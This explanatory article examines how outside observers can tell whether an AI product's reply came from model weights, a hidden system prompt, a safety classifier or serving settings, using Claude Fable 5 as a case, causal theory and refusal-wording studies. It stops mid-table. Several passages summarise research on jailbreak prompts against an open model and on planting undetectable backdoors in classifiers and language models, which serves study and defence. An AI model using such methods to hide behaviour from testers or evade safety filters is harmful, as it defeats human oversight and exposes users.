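# Telling whether the model, the prompt or a safety classifier caused an AI system's answer: what outside observation can and cannot show

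## What parts of an AI product shape its answers?

A chatbot or other AI product consists of a language model and the software around it. The model predicts, piece by piece, how a given text continues, using a large set of numbers called weights, which a company sets by training the model on text. The surrounding software adds instructions that the user usually does not see, checks requests and replies for dangerous content, and in some products picks which of several models will answer. Each part that can change the reply is a layer. People who ask why a system answered as it did are asking which layer was responsible, often without realizing it, and most of them have only the replies to judge by.

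What to do about an answer depends on which part of the product caused it. A developer can edit a badly worded instruction in an afternoon, while a fault in the weights may require new training. A researcher who ranks models also needs to know that the scores reflect the models and not the filters in front of them.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published enough about the layers of its products for an outsider to follow a request through most of them. Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, is a convenient example.

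### One request, in order

In Anthropic's apps, the model always receives more than the user's message. Every conversation opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before that message, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The app may also add the user's saved preferences, a chosen writing style and notes from earlier chats, so the model can receive different text from two people who type the same question. The programmer Simon Willison found that Claude described rules for ending a conversation that were missing from the published prompt. When he asked about them, Claude replied that blocks for particular features and tools follow the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that many chats use versions of the prompt that it does not publish.

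Next, a classifier checks the input. A classifier is an automated system that sorts text into categories, here "allowed" and "not allowed". At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic described its classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect misuse and stop the main model from responding. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's replies to train a competing one).

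A router chooses which model answers. Some products route every request, for example by difficulty. With Fable 5, the user picks the model, and the product switches to another one, called a fallback, only after a classifier fires. In June 2026 the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

Then a model writes the reply, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as probable as the other at T = 1 and about 28 times as probable at T = 0.3. Replies therefore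 vary much less from one attempt to the next at T = 0.3.

*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025), a small student project, used a temperature of 0.3 for general chat. It sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, and cut off every reply at 256 tokens. Newer models add a setting for how long they reason before answering. The technology newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 has five levels of effort, from low to max, and also adjusts its reasoning to the request.

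The product may then check the model's output, though every check takes some computing time. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such checks, define a guardrail as a filter that acts on the model's finished output. They compare three designs: a provider's moderation service that returns a risk score, a small classifier trained for the job, and a second large language model instructed to accept or reject the output. Anthropic's biology classifiers fire both when a user asks for a covered task and when the model produces harmful output, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

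A refusal is a reply in which the model itself writes something like "I can't help with that", while a block occurs when a classifier stops the exchange. After a block, the product may display a stock sentence that reads much like a refusal. The interface is the last layer, and it displays whatever text reaches it, with or without a notice that something intervened. A change without a notice is a silent intervention. Anthropic committed to telling users about every fallback from Fable 5.

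Abdulkadir writes most of this chain as two steps. The model f takes the system prompt s and the user's text u and produces a reply, r = f(s, u). A classifier g then scores the pair (u, r). If the score reaches a threshold, the user receives a canned refusal instead of r. In an ordinary chat app, the user controls little besides u.

### Four kinds of cause

A layer caused a feature of a reply if the feature would have been absent or less likely had that layer been different and everything else the same. The definition includes "less likely" because sampling involves chance.

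A **model-level cause** lies in the weights of the model that wrote the reply. For example, Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. Its weights contain nothing about a football match played that August, so it cannot give the score with web search off.

A **prompt-level cause** lies in text that the provider or a developer adds to what the model reads. For example, the instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) forbid drawing known characters. They include a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it, and Claude names Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Anthropic's updates to its app prompts do not apply to the service it sells to developers, so a developer could send the same request without that rule. If the model then drew Sonic, the app's refusal had a prompt-level cause.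 If it still declined, training alone was enough to produce the refusal.

An instruction in the system prompt can easily be mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude not to give a dose from memory when a parent asks about over-the-counter medicine for a child and Claude cannot find the product's label. A parent who gets no number may suppose that the model doesn't know one. A prompt can also supply knowledge that the model didn't get from training. The same prompt describes the events of Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". Opus 5 can therefore give a correct account of the suspension in the app even though its training data ended earlier.

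A **classifier-level cause** is a separate automated check that blocks, replaces or reroutes a request or reply. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes a typical case. Patro maintains salmon, a program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data, and wanted Fable 5's help rewriting it in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro had ported other programs from the same laboratory with Opus models without much trouble, and wanted to know why this one failed. The biology classifier probably flagged the request, even though the task was software engineering, because at launch Anthropic sent most biology-related requests to the fallback model. The post's title criticizes the model, but its first complaint is about a request that a classifier kept from the model.

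A **serving-level cause** lies in how the company runs the model: reasoning effort, sampling, caching (the reuse of earlier computation), the handling of long conversations, or a software fault. With Abdulkadir's limit of 256 tokens, a long letter would break off partway, even though the model could have continued it and no instruction or classifier stopped it.

### Who can see what

Black-box observation means sending inputs to a system and recording the outputs and their timing, without seeing the parts inside. How much an observer can learn this way depends on their access.

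An ordinary user sees the reply, the delay, the name of the selected model and any notice. For current Claude models, Anthropic also publishes one version of the core system prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, so a user can't be sure which instructions applied to a given conversation.

An API customer is a developer whose software sends requests directly to an endpoint, an address at which the provider serves a model. The customer writes the system prompt, names the model, can choose settings such as reasoning effort, and may also be able to choose whether to use fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 with the optional fallback switched on and could still separately count the requests that Fable had refused. Using the API therefore removes some of the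 uncertainty about prompts and routing, but the customer still cannot see the weights or the classifier's rules, and must rely on the provider's account of any text the provider inserts.

What invited evaluators can access depends on their agreement with the company. Before the launch of Fable 5, outside testers and the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to break its safeguards. Some partner organisations received Claude Mythos 5, which is more useful for tracing causes because it is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. An organisation with access to both Fable and Mythos can send each the same request many times. If the replies differ consistently, the safeguards are the most likely cause, provided that the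 prompts and settings match.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 still describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic invites organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos. Those given access remain outside observers, because they can compare the two configurations but cannot inspect the internals of either.

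### Where the layers run together

The four categories assume that the layers are separate, and in places they are not.

Some classifiers read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Such a classifier can be very small because the model has already done most of the interpretation. But unlike a stand-alone filter, it depends on the model. If the company retrains the model, the activations change, and the classifier may start flagging different requests even though nobody has changed it. An engineer could reasonably attribute the new blocks to either the model or the classifier.

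Other classifiers add text without blocking anything. The system prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both mention reminders that Anthropic may send the model "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", and list six, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations. Suppose a classifier fires on a harmless question about network security, the product inserts the cyber warning, and the model then writes a guarded answer. The model wrote the whole answer, but by the definitions above the immediate cause of its guarded tone is prompt-level, with a classifier-level cause behind it. Removing either the classifier or the warning would make the guarded tone disappear.

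Fallback also changes several layers at once. A request that falls back from Fable to Opus 5 reaches different weights, and in the app Opus 5 has its own system prompt. That prompt includes a note that the user may have selected Fable and may be confused about the switch.

A prompt's instructions work only as far as training has made the model follow them. Abdulkadir tested 48 combinations of safety instructions and filter settings on an open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, keeping its weights fixed. With no instructions and no filter, 49 of 50 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety rules) drew a harmful reply. With the filter still off, adding all four safety instructions, which told the model to refuse such requests, reduced that only to 48. A model with stricter training might have followed the same instructions.

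The experiment was small, and the classifier used as the filter also labeled which replies were harmful, so the exact rates deserve little weight. But the instructions almost always failed, which is harder to explain by chance. When a prompt does work, its wording and the model's training together cause the result, and it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

### Fable 5's biology answers in August 2026

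Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It feared that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and it chose to use a crude classifier rather than delay the release. As a result, people who selected Fable 5 and asked about biology mostly got answers from Opus.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy for Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 on, which put it in second place. When Vals AI counted refused questions as failures, accuracy fell to 55.56% and Fable 5 ranked 94th, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered about 38% of the questions. Neither score measures the Fable 5 model's own ability in science, because the higher one includes Opus 4.8's answers and the lower one counts every block as a wrong answer.

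On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had retrained the biology classifier. Its staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the rules, and checked that the new classifier still generally flagged dangerous material. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly went to Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback model. The 85% figure counts only fallbacks, so it doesn't show what share of all biology questions received a different answer or how much better the answers became.

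The announcement attributes the drop in Fable 5's fallbacks to the classifier alone. Someone who asked Fable 5 about blood tests in June and again in late August would probably have noticed a change, and would naturally have assumed that Anthropic had improved the model's medical knowledge. Even a user who had read the announcement could mistake the cause of a change, because the fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August. A virology student whose questions fell back both times would have received answers from two different models, for a reason unrelated to the classifier's new rules.

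## Can inputs and outputs alone identify the part responsible?

Inputs and outputs alone cannot identify the part responsible, however many of them an observer collects. For any product with a hidden prompt and filters, a single model with neither could in principle give the same replies to the same inputs, equally often. People still often trace replies to the right part because they also know something about how companies build these products. How much they can work out from that knowledge depends on what it means for a part to have caused a reply.

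### What it means for a layer to cause a reply

A layer can be defined as a cause of an answer if the answer would have been absent or less likely had the layer been different. This definition owes most to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if some event had not occurred. Lewis thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Lawyers know the same idea as the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A.

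The definition is about what caused one particular reply. The computer scientist Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this actual causation and contrasts it with type causation, which general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer" describe. For example, a biology classifier may block most questions about viruses but have played no part in one particular refusal.

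Lewis also allowed for chance. In his example, a bomb is wired to a Geiger counter, someone turns a dial, and the bomb goes off. It might have gone off anyway, but turning the dial was still a cause because an explosion would have been much less likely without it. Suppose a model gives guarded answers to a question in 90% of attempts when the product inserts a warning, and in 30% when it doesn't. Under Lewis's test, the warning is a cause of every guarded answer that follows it. Yet if the warning never makes an answer less guarded, a third of those answers would have been guarded without it, and their wording may not show which ones.

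"Had the layer been different" also doesn't specify what would replace the layer. The encyclopedia's example is Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for the cake. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer therefore holds that a causal claim always compares both the cause and the outcome with alternatives. An auditor who reports that the system prompt made a reply curt could be comparing that prompt with no prompt at all or with the same prompt minus one line about brevity, and the two comparisons could lead to different conclusions.

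### A filter that blocks what the model would have refused

Suppose a user asks for something that the input filter blocks and that the model would have refused anyway. The filter stops the request before it reaches the model, yet it fails the but-for test, because the user would still have got no help without it.

Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's hits nothing. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, but Suzy's throw still caused it to break.

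Halpern deals with such cases by writing down how the parts depend on one another and then holding some of them at their actual values. Let F be 1 if the filter fires, D be 1 if the model has a disposition to refuse this request, W be 1 if the model writes a refusal, and N be 1 if the user gets no help. Then:

W = 1 if D = 1 and F = 0, and otherwise W = 0

N = 1 if F = 1 or W = 1, and otherwise N = 0

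In the actual case, F and D are both 1, W is 0 because the model never ran, and N is 1. Setting F to 0 leads the model to refuse, so N stays at 1 and the filter fails the but-for test. But if W is held at its actual value of 0 while F is set to 0, N becomes 0, so the filter counts as a cause. The model's disposition does not count as a cause under the same procedure, because when the filter fires as it actually did, N is 1 whatever the value of D.

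Halpern and Pearl's earlier *Causes and Explanations* lets the analyst change the other parts as well, for instance by imagining a model with no disposition to refuse. This approach also identifies the filter as a cause, but it needs an extra condition to exclude the model's disposition.

Pre-emption can mislead anyone who compares a filtered product with an unfiltered one. The filter fired on this request, but neither product helps the user, so a tester who checks only whether the user gets help may conclude that the filter never fired. The user would get help only if the provider removed the filter and also changed the model.

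An output filter can fire even when the model has written a complete refusal, and the product then displays its stock sentence in place of the model's words. In a later theory, from 2000, Lewis tests for causation by asking whether small changes to the supposed cause would have changed whether, when or how the effect occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a major and a sergeant who shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so only a different order from the major would have changed what they did. The filter is in the major's position, because the user would see different words if the company reworded the stock sentence, but not if the model had phrased its refusal differently.

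Lewis's later test counts too many things as causes, however, if every detail of the reply is part of the effect. A busy server may delay a refusal by two seconds, but few people would say that the server caused the refusal. Critics of Lewis make the same point with a man who takes poison after a large dinner and dies slowly as a result. The dinner explains why his death was slow, but not why he died. It's safer to specify which feature of the reply is being explained. When the model and the output filter both refuse, the filter caused the wording on the screen, but the user would have gone without help even if the filter had not intervened.

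### A prompt that works because training made the model obey

Abdulkadir's safety instructions had almost no effect on an open model that hadn't learned to follow them. If a model that has learned to follow such instructions refuses a request because the prompt forbids it, the refusal required both the instruction and the training to follow it.

Halpern analyses this structure with the example of a forest that burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Each factor passes the but-for test, because the forest would not have burned without it, so each is a cause. Likewise, the prompt and the training are both causes of the refusal. Someone who calls it "mostly the prompt" is applying a further rule, usually without stating it.

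People usually name whatever was unusual as the cause. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, people blame the gardener rather than the Queen, although the flowers would also have lived if she had watered them. Likewise, an engineer who adds an instruction and sees refusals the next day will blame the instruction, because the model's training hadn't changed. That is sensible for deciding what to edit, but it doesn't show that another model would have reacted to the instruction in the same way.

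A refusal can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. The refusal to draw Sonic would be an example if training alone would also have produced it. Removing just one of the causes would then change nothing. The earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions count each as a cause, while Halpern's 2015 definition counts only the pair and calls each member "part" of a cause. But Halpern also shows that each factor is a cause under the 2015 definition if the analyst adds variables that record whether the outcome came about through one factor alone, the other alone, or both. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock ask what makes a causal model appropriate, and for AI products the answer will depend partly on why someone wants to know the cause.

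Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on a final definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) sets out twelve formal definitions, shows that one is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, and argues for a different one. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful. The dispute has limited effect here, because the three definitions Halpern compares give different answers in only one of the cases above, the refusal with two sufficient causes. All three give the same answer whenever a single factor passes the but-for test, and all three count Suzy as the one who broke the bottle.

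### A single model can give the same replies

All these tests require someone to work out what would have happened if one layer had changed and the rest had stayed the same. An outsider usually can't make that change and has only the messages sent and the replies received.

Let x be everything the user sends, y everything the product returns, and S(y | x) the probability that it returns y when it receives x. The product has a hidden prompt s, a model M, an input filter f, an output filter g and a canned reply c. (Abdulkadir instead used f for the model.) M(r | s, x) is the probability that the model writes the draft r after reading s and x. The input filter gives f(x) = 1 if it blocks the request and 0 if not, and the output filter gives g(x, r) = 1 if it blocks the draft and 0 if not.

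When f(x) = 1, the user always receives c. When f(x) = 0, the probability of any reply y other than c is

S(y | x) = M(y | s, x) × (1 − g(x, y))

and the probability of the canned reply is

S(c | x) = M(c | s, x) × (1 − g(x, c)) + Σ M(r | s, x) × g(x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible drafts r. The part before the plus sign covers attempts in which the model happens to write the canned sentence itself. The sum covers attempts in which the output filter replaces a draft. Suppose that, for some request, the model writes c itself in 10% of attempts and the filter replaces the draft in another 20%. The user then sees c in 30% of attempts.

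For any given x, the values S(y | x) are never negative and add up to 1, so a model M\* could have them as its output probabilities, with M\*(y | x) = S(y | x) for every x and y. A second product consists of M\* alone, with no hidden prompt and no filters. In the example, M\* itself writes the canned sentence in 30% of attempts.

Suppose an observer questions one of the two products without knowing which. The observer sends x₁, receives y₁, uses that reply to choose x₂, and continues for as long as they like. How they choose each question depends only on the record so far, and both products give reply y to input x with probability S(y | x). Multiplying the probabilities of each question and reply gives the probability of the whole record, so that probability is the same for both products. The two products are observationally equivalent, meaning that they return the same replies with the same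 probabilities to every input, and the observer can't distinguish them by asking more questions or choosing them more cleverly.

The proof also holds if a blocked request goes to a fallback model instead of drawing a canned reply, since the fallback's replies become part of S. It works in reverse too, with a filtered product imitating an unfiltered one. If a model writes c itself in 30% of attempts, a second model could write a nonsense word on exactly those occasions, and an output filter could replace that word with c. Users of the two products would see the same replies.

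An engineer could build M\* by putting the prompt, the filters and the old model into one program and calling the whole program a model. A competitor that trained its own model on the product's replies would build a rough copy of M\*. If the training data included blocked requests, the competitor's model could learn to write the stock sentence without a filter.

### Adding timing and memory

The proof also covers traces other than words, such as timing, which the observer receives too. A block from a filter, for example, may arrive sooner than a written answer. Let y include the text, the time each piece of it arrived, and any notice or error code. S(y | x) is then the joint probability of all of these, and the proof goes through as before. M\* now has to match the delays as well as the words, which it can do by waiting or stopping early.

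A product's replies can also depend on earlier messages. For example, it might treat an account more strictly after a blocked request. To allow for this, let h be the full record of messages and replies so far, with their times, from every account the observer uses, and replace S(y | x) with S(y | h, x). If the product keeps a hidden risk score for the account, S(y | h, x) averages over the possible scores, weighted by their probability given h. M\* can therefore work from h without the score.

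The proof does not cover a layer that the observer can control, because that layer is then part of the input. An API customer who writes the system prompt can change one line, send the same message many times and measure how the replies shift. The provider's filters and any text the provider adds stay hidden, so the proof still applies to them.

### Older results on black boxes

Edward Moore proved the classic results in his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines". He considered machines with a finite number of internal states. Such a machine receives a symbol, moves to a new state and outputs a symbol. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. Machines with different internal states can behave identically in every possible experiment. Moore showed how to reduce a machine to the smallest one that behaves the same way, and an experimenter can't learn more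 about the design than that smallest machine contains.

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), whose chapter on the black box covers systems that an investigator can't fully observe. *The Black Box*, an online summary of that chapter, argues from electrical engineering that behaviour doesn't reveal how a network of relays is connected, because indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour. An investigator can learn the box's structure only up to isomorphism, meaning that any machine with the same pattern of behaviour would fit equally well. In one of Ashby's examples, an axle that turns against a spring and drives a wheel through a thick liquid behaves the same way as two machines that look nothing like it.

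Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in an experiment nobody has run. If the maximum number of internal states is known and every state can be reached from every other, a long enough experiment can identify the machine, except that it can't distinguish it from machines that always behave the same way. This is of no practical use for a chatbot, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens each.

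Someone can also deliberately hide a difference among the untested inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the decision on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

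The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor returns whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise the original classifier decides. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

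The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse) and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumptions. The result applies to classifiers, not to chatbots that write free text. Someone who read the code might well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide, but still couldn't find an input that triggers it. For certain simple networks built from random features, the same researchers constructed backdoors that efficient tests can't detect even with access to all the weights and training data. Those proofs rely on other hard mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

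Ordinary safety filters are much easier to find than these backdoors, because a filter has to fire on requests that ordinary people write, while a signature backdoor fires only for someone with the key. So the result mainly matters for claims that a product has no hidden behaviour. Black-box testing can't establish such a claim if the provider is determined to hide the behaviour.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that one common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. The attacker installs this kind only through the labels on training examples, which mark each input as a trigger or not, so the training procedure must learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested two rules that depended on a secret key on four language models with 7 to 9 billion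 parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together with the easily learned rule, and both stayed at chance with the cryptographically hard one.

Unlike someone who sees only replies, Kaneko's defender has the model's full weights and a supply of labelled triggers. The theorem also doesn't cover the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, which plant the backdoor without relying on labels.

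### How assumptions break the tie

The equivalence proof only requires that M\* be possible, but people who know the industry would consider it an unlikely design. A company would have to train a single model to reproduce a filter's mistakes, stock wording and delays, and it would normally have no reason to do so. When Anthropic wanted fewer biology fallbacks from Fable 5, for example, it retrained a classifier.

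Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how such knowledge combines with observations. Let A be the explanation that an input filter blocked a request, B the explanation that an ordinary model refused it, and E what the observer saw. Then:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side gives the posterior odds, which compare the two explanations after the observation. The last bracket gives the prior odds, which compare them before it. The bracket between them is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under A as under B. Suppose an observer initially thinks an ordinary refusal is four times as probable as a block by a filter, so the prior odds of a block are 1 to 4. The observer then sees something that is 20 times as probable under a block as under an ordinary refusal. The posterior odds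 are 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1 in favour of a block. The observer can combine several clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided the clues are independent of one another under each explanation.

The likelihood ratio between a filtered product and its exact mimic M\* is 1 for every possible observation, so the odds between them never change. Suppose an observer gives the filter a prior probability of 50%, an ordinary model 49.95% and the mimic 0.05%. Overwhelming evidence can rule out the ordinary model, but the odds of the filter over the mimic stay at 1,000 to 1. The observer's final confidence in the filter can't exceed those odds, which come entirely from assumptions about what companies build.

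Those assumptions therefore need support of their own. Published descriptions of a product's design, engineering costs and the provider's notices all provide some support, though a notice can be wrong. The assumptions also hold better for some products than for others. Anthropic had announced separate filters for Fable 5, so the prior odds heavily favoured them at launch. If a smaller company trained its model on another product's replies, the mimic is a realistic possibility, and a stock sentence is much weaker evidence of a filter.

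### Four claims that need different evidence

People who complain about an AI product often claim all at once that its behaviour changed, that the company added a hidden layer, that this layer produced the reply they received, and that the company intended it to do so. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

A change in behaviour is a change in S itself, so an outsider can detect it without knowing the design. They send the same inputs before and after, often enough to rule out chance, and compare the replies. It is much harder to show that nothing changed, because the change may affect only inputs that nobody tried.

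Whether a separate layer exists is a question about design, so the equivalence proof applies in full. Someone who compared Fable 5's blood-test answers from June and late August 2026 could have shown that they differed, but not whether Anthropic had changed a classifier or the model's weights. They would have needed Anthropic's announcement or good assumptions about how the company works to determine that.

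Even full knowledge of the design may not settle which layer produced a particular reply. In the product whose users see the canned sentence in 30% of attempts at some request (10% from the model and 20% from the output filter), a user who knows these numbers and receives the sentence can say only that the filter was responsible with probability two thirds. The provider could look up the answer in its logs, if it keeps them. Pre-emption would remain a problem even with more precise numbers, because a log may show that the filter acted but not whether the user would have got help without it.

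The company's intentions are not part of S(y | x). Safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately made broad blocked Patro's request for help rewriting RNA software. A company that wanted a narrow classifier but trained it badly could have blocked the same request with the same message. Even the deliberate breadth of the safeguards doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic meant them to stop the rewriting of a program. An investigator would need the company's internal documents or testimony from the people who wrote the rules to find out.

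## What does the wording of a reply show?

Wording can make one explanation more likely than another, because a filter usually sends a prewritten message, while a model composes its reply to fit the request. But wording alone rarely shows which layer was responsible, because models also learn stock sentences, and a product can have a model write the message that follows a block.

### Stored sentences and composed refusals

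Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers developers a filter called Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when the filter blocks a request, it returns a message the developer configured beforehand, and the system discards anything the model was producing. If the filter flags the model's reply, it replaces the reply with the configured message or masks the sensitive parts.

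Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, a manual from a business software company, shows the text a developer sees after such a block: "Blocked due to policy violation." The accompanying data lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model but zero tokens, so Claude did not write the text. Someone who saw only that sentence and the model's name would probably think Claude had refused.

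Models usually give a reason when they write a refusal themselves. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases, the model wrote a reply that didn't deliver what the user wanted. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 39% supplied some safer information instead, and 23% gave no reason. The provider's filter stopped a further 2% of requests, so the model returned no text.

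### The same sentence for unrelated requests

If a product answers a question about locks and a question about a celebrity with the same sentence, that suggests a stored message. The clue is weaker if the model itself often repeats the same refusal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused 157 of the requests from Li and colleagues, and about two thirds of those refusals read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, refused 171 requests and gave a bare refusal only seven times.

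These counts give rough likelihood ratios. A filter with one stored sentence gives the same reply to any two requests it blocks. Two GPT-4o refusals would both use its usual sentence about 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), so a match is only 2.3 times as probable under the filter. Two Opus 4.6 refusals would both be bare about 0.17% of the time (0.041 × 0.041), so a match is about 600 times as probable under the filter if the model's longer refusals never match word for word. Both calculations treat the two refusals as independent, which overstates the ratios if some kinds of request regularly draw bare refusals.

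Stock sentences can come from training. Li and colleagues recorded no filter blocks for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, yet 77% of its refusals were bare, typically "I can't fulfill that request." In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its adjustable safety filters off, then with them set to block only the most likely harms. Its most common refusal sentences were the same in both settings, so those filters probably didn't produce them.

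Companies may want this uniformity. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI specification under which a refusal should typically be one sentence that briefly apologizes and states that the assistant can't help. Training data can also make a fixed opening more likely. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a published safety-training dataset and found that most of those containing a refusal opened with a refusal phrase and then gave reasons.

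A system prompt can also produce identically worded replies. If a bank instructs its chatbot to answer every off-topic question with "I can only help with your account", the model may write exactly that sentence each time, and the prompt is the cause.

### Replies that ignore the content of the request

A reply that mentions nothing from the request could be a stored message, but it could also come from a model that has learned to refuse briefly. The second explanation is weaker for OpenAI's newer models, since 9% of GPT-5.3's refusals were bare, compared with 92% of GPT-4o's.

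A reply that mentions the request's subject may still come from a filter. Infor's example labels the blocked request "VIOLENCE", and an app could store a different sentence for each such label. Developers can also replace the default block message with any message they like, according to AWS's *Use AI Guardrails for Amazon Q in Connect*, the manual for a customer-service product.

A product could also have a model write a polite explanation of each block, or pass the request to a fallback model, as Fable 5 does. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar switch from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to GPT-5.2 for high-risk cybersecurity requests. The user may then receive a refusal that discusses their code in detail, even though a classifier determined which model wrote it.

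### A sudden change of tone or language

A single model changes its tone with the subject, so a turn from jokes to formal caution within one reply may, but need not, mean that a different model has taken over. Li and colleagues found that 23% of refusals about sex crimes expressed sympathy or concern for the user, compared with 8% of refusals about hate speech.

Training can set the tone too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes "warm" and "cold" versions of the same model. On medical questions, the original Llama-70B gave 633 replies that counted as refusals, the warm version 50 and the cold version 710. The count relied on phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI", so the warm version may have refused less often, or may just have worded its refusals differently.

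Text added by the product, such as the reminders Anthropic inserts, can also make a reply more guarded. OpenAI has described "safety summaries", which could have the same effect because they carry context from earlier messages into later replies.

A user who writes in Hindi and receives one English sentence may be seeing a stored message that nobody translated, but a model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples could produce the same reply. The language of the question can also change how a model declines. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models shifted towards deflection, withholding help without openly refusing, when users wrote in Chinese. A bilingual user might suspect a separate filter for Chinese, but the wording alone couldn't show whether there was one.

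Refusal style also changes quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. An apology in one of their current products therefore hints at an old stored sentence or a different model. It is weak evidence elsewhere, since Alibaba's Qwen3-32B apologised in 61% of its refusals. An observer needs to know the particular model's normal style, and a formal test of which model answered requires comparing many replies.

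### Classifying refusals from text

Researchers who count refusals in thousands of replies use software to identify them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common methods: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained to recognise refusals, and asking a general language model to judge.

In 2024, *Cannot or Should Not?* supplied data for training classifiers to sort refusals by type. The data included more than 8,400 human-labeled examples, plus 5,000 synthetic examples for each of 16 categories of refusal. The categories covered things a model can't do and things it shouldn't do.

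Later researchers compared several methods with human judgement. Khorramrouz and Levy searched for stock phrases first and gave the remaining replies to a language model, which sorted them into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), on biological risks, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) both compared phrase matching with a trained classifier.

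| Method | Study | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% |
| Phrase matching | *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% |
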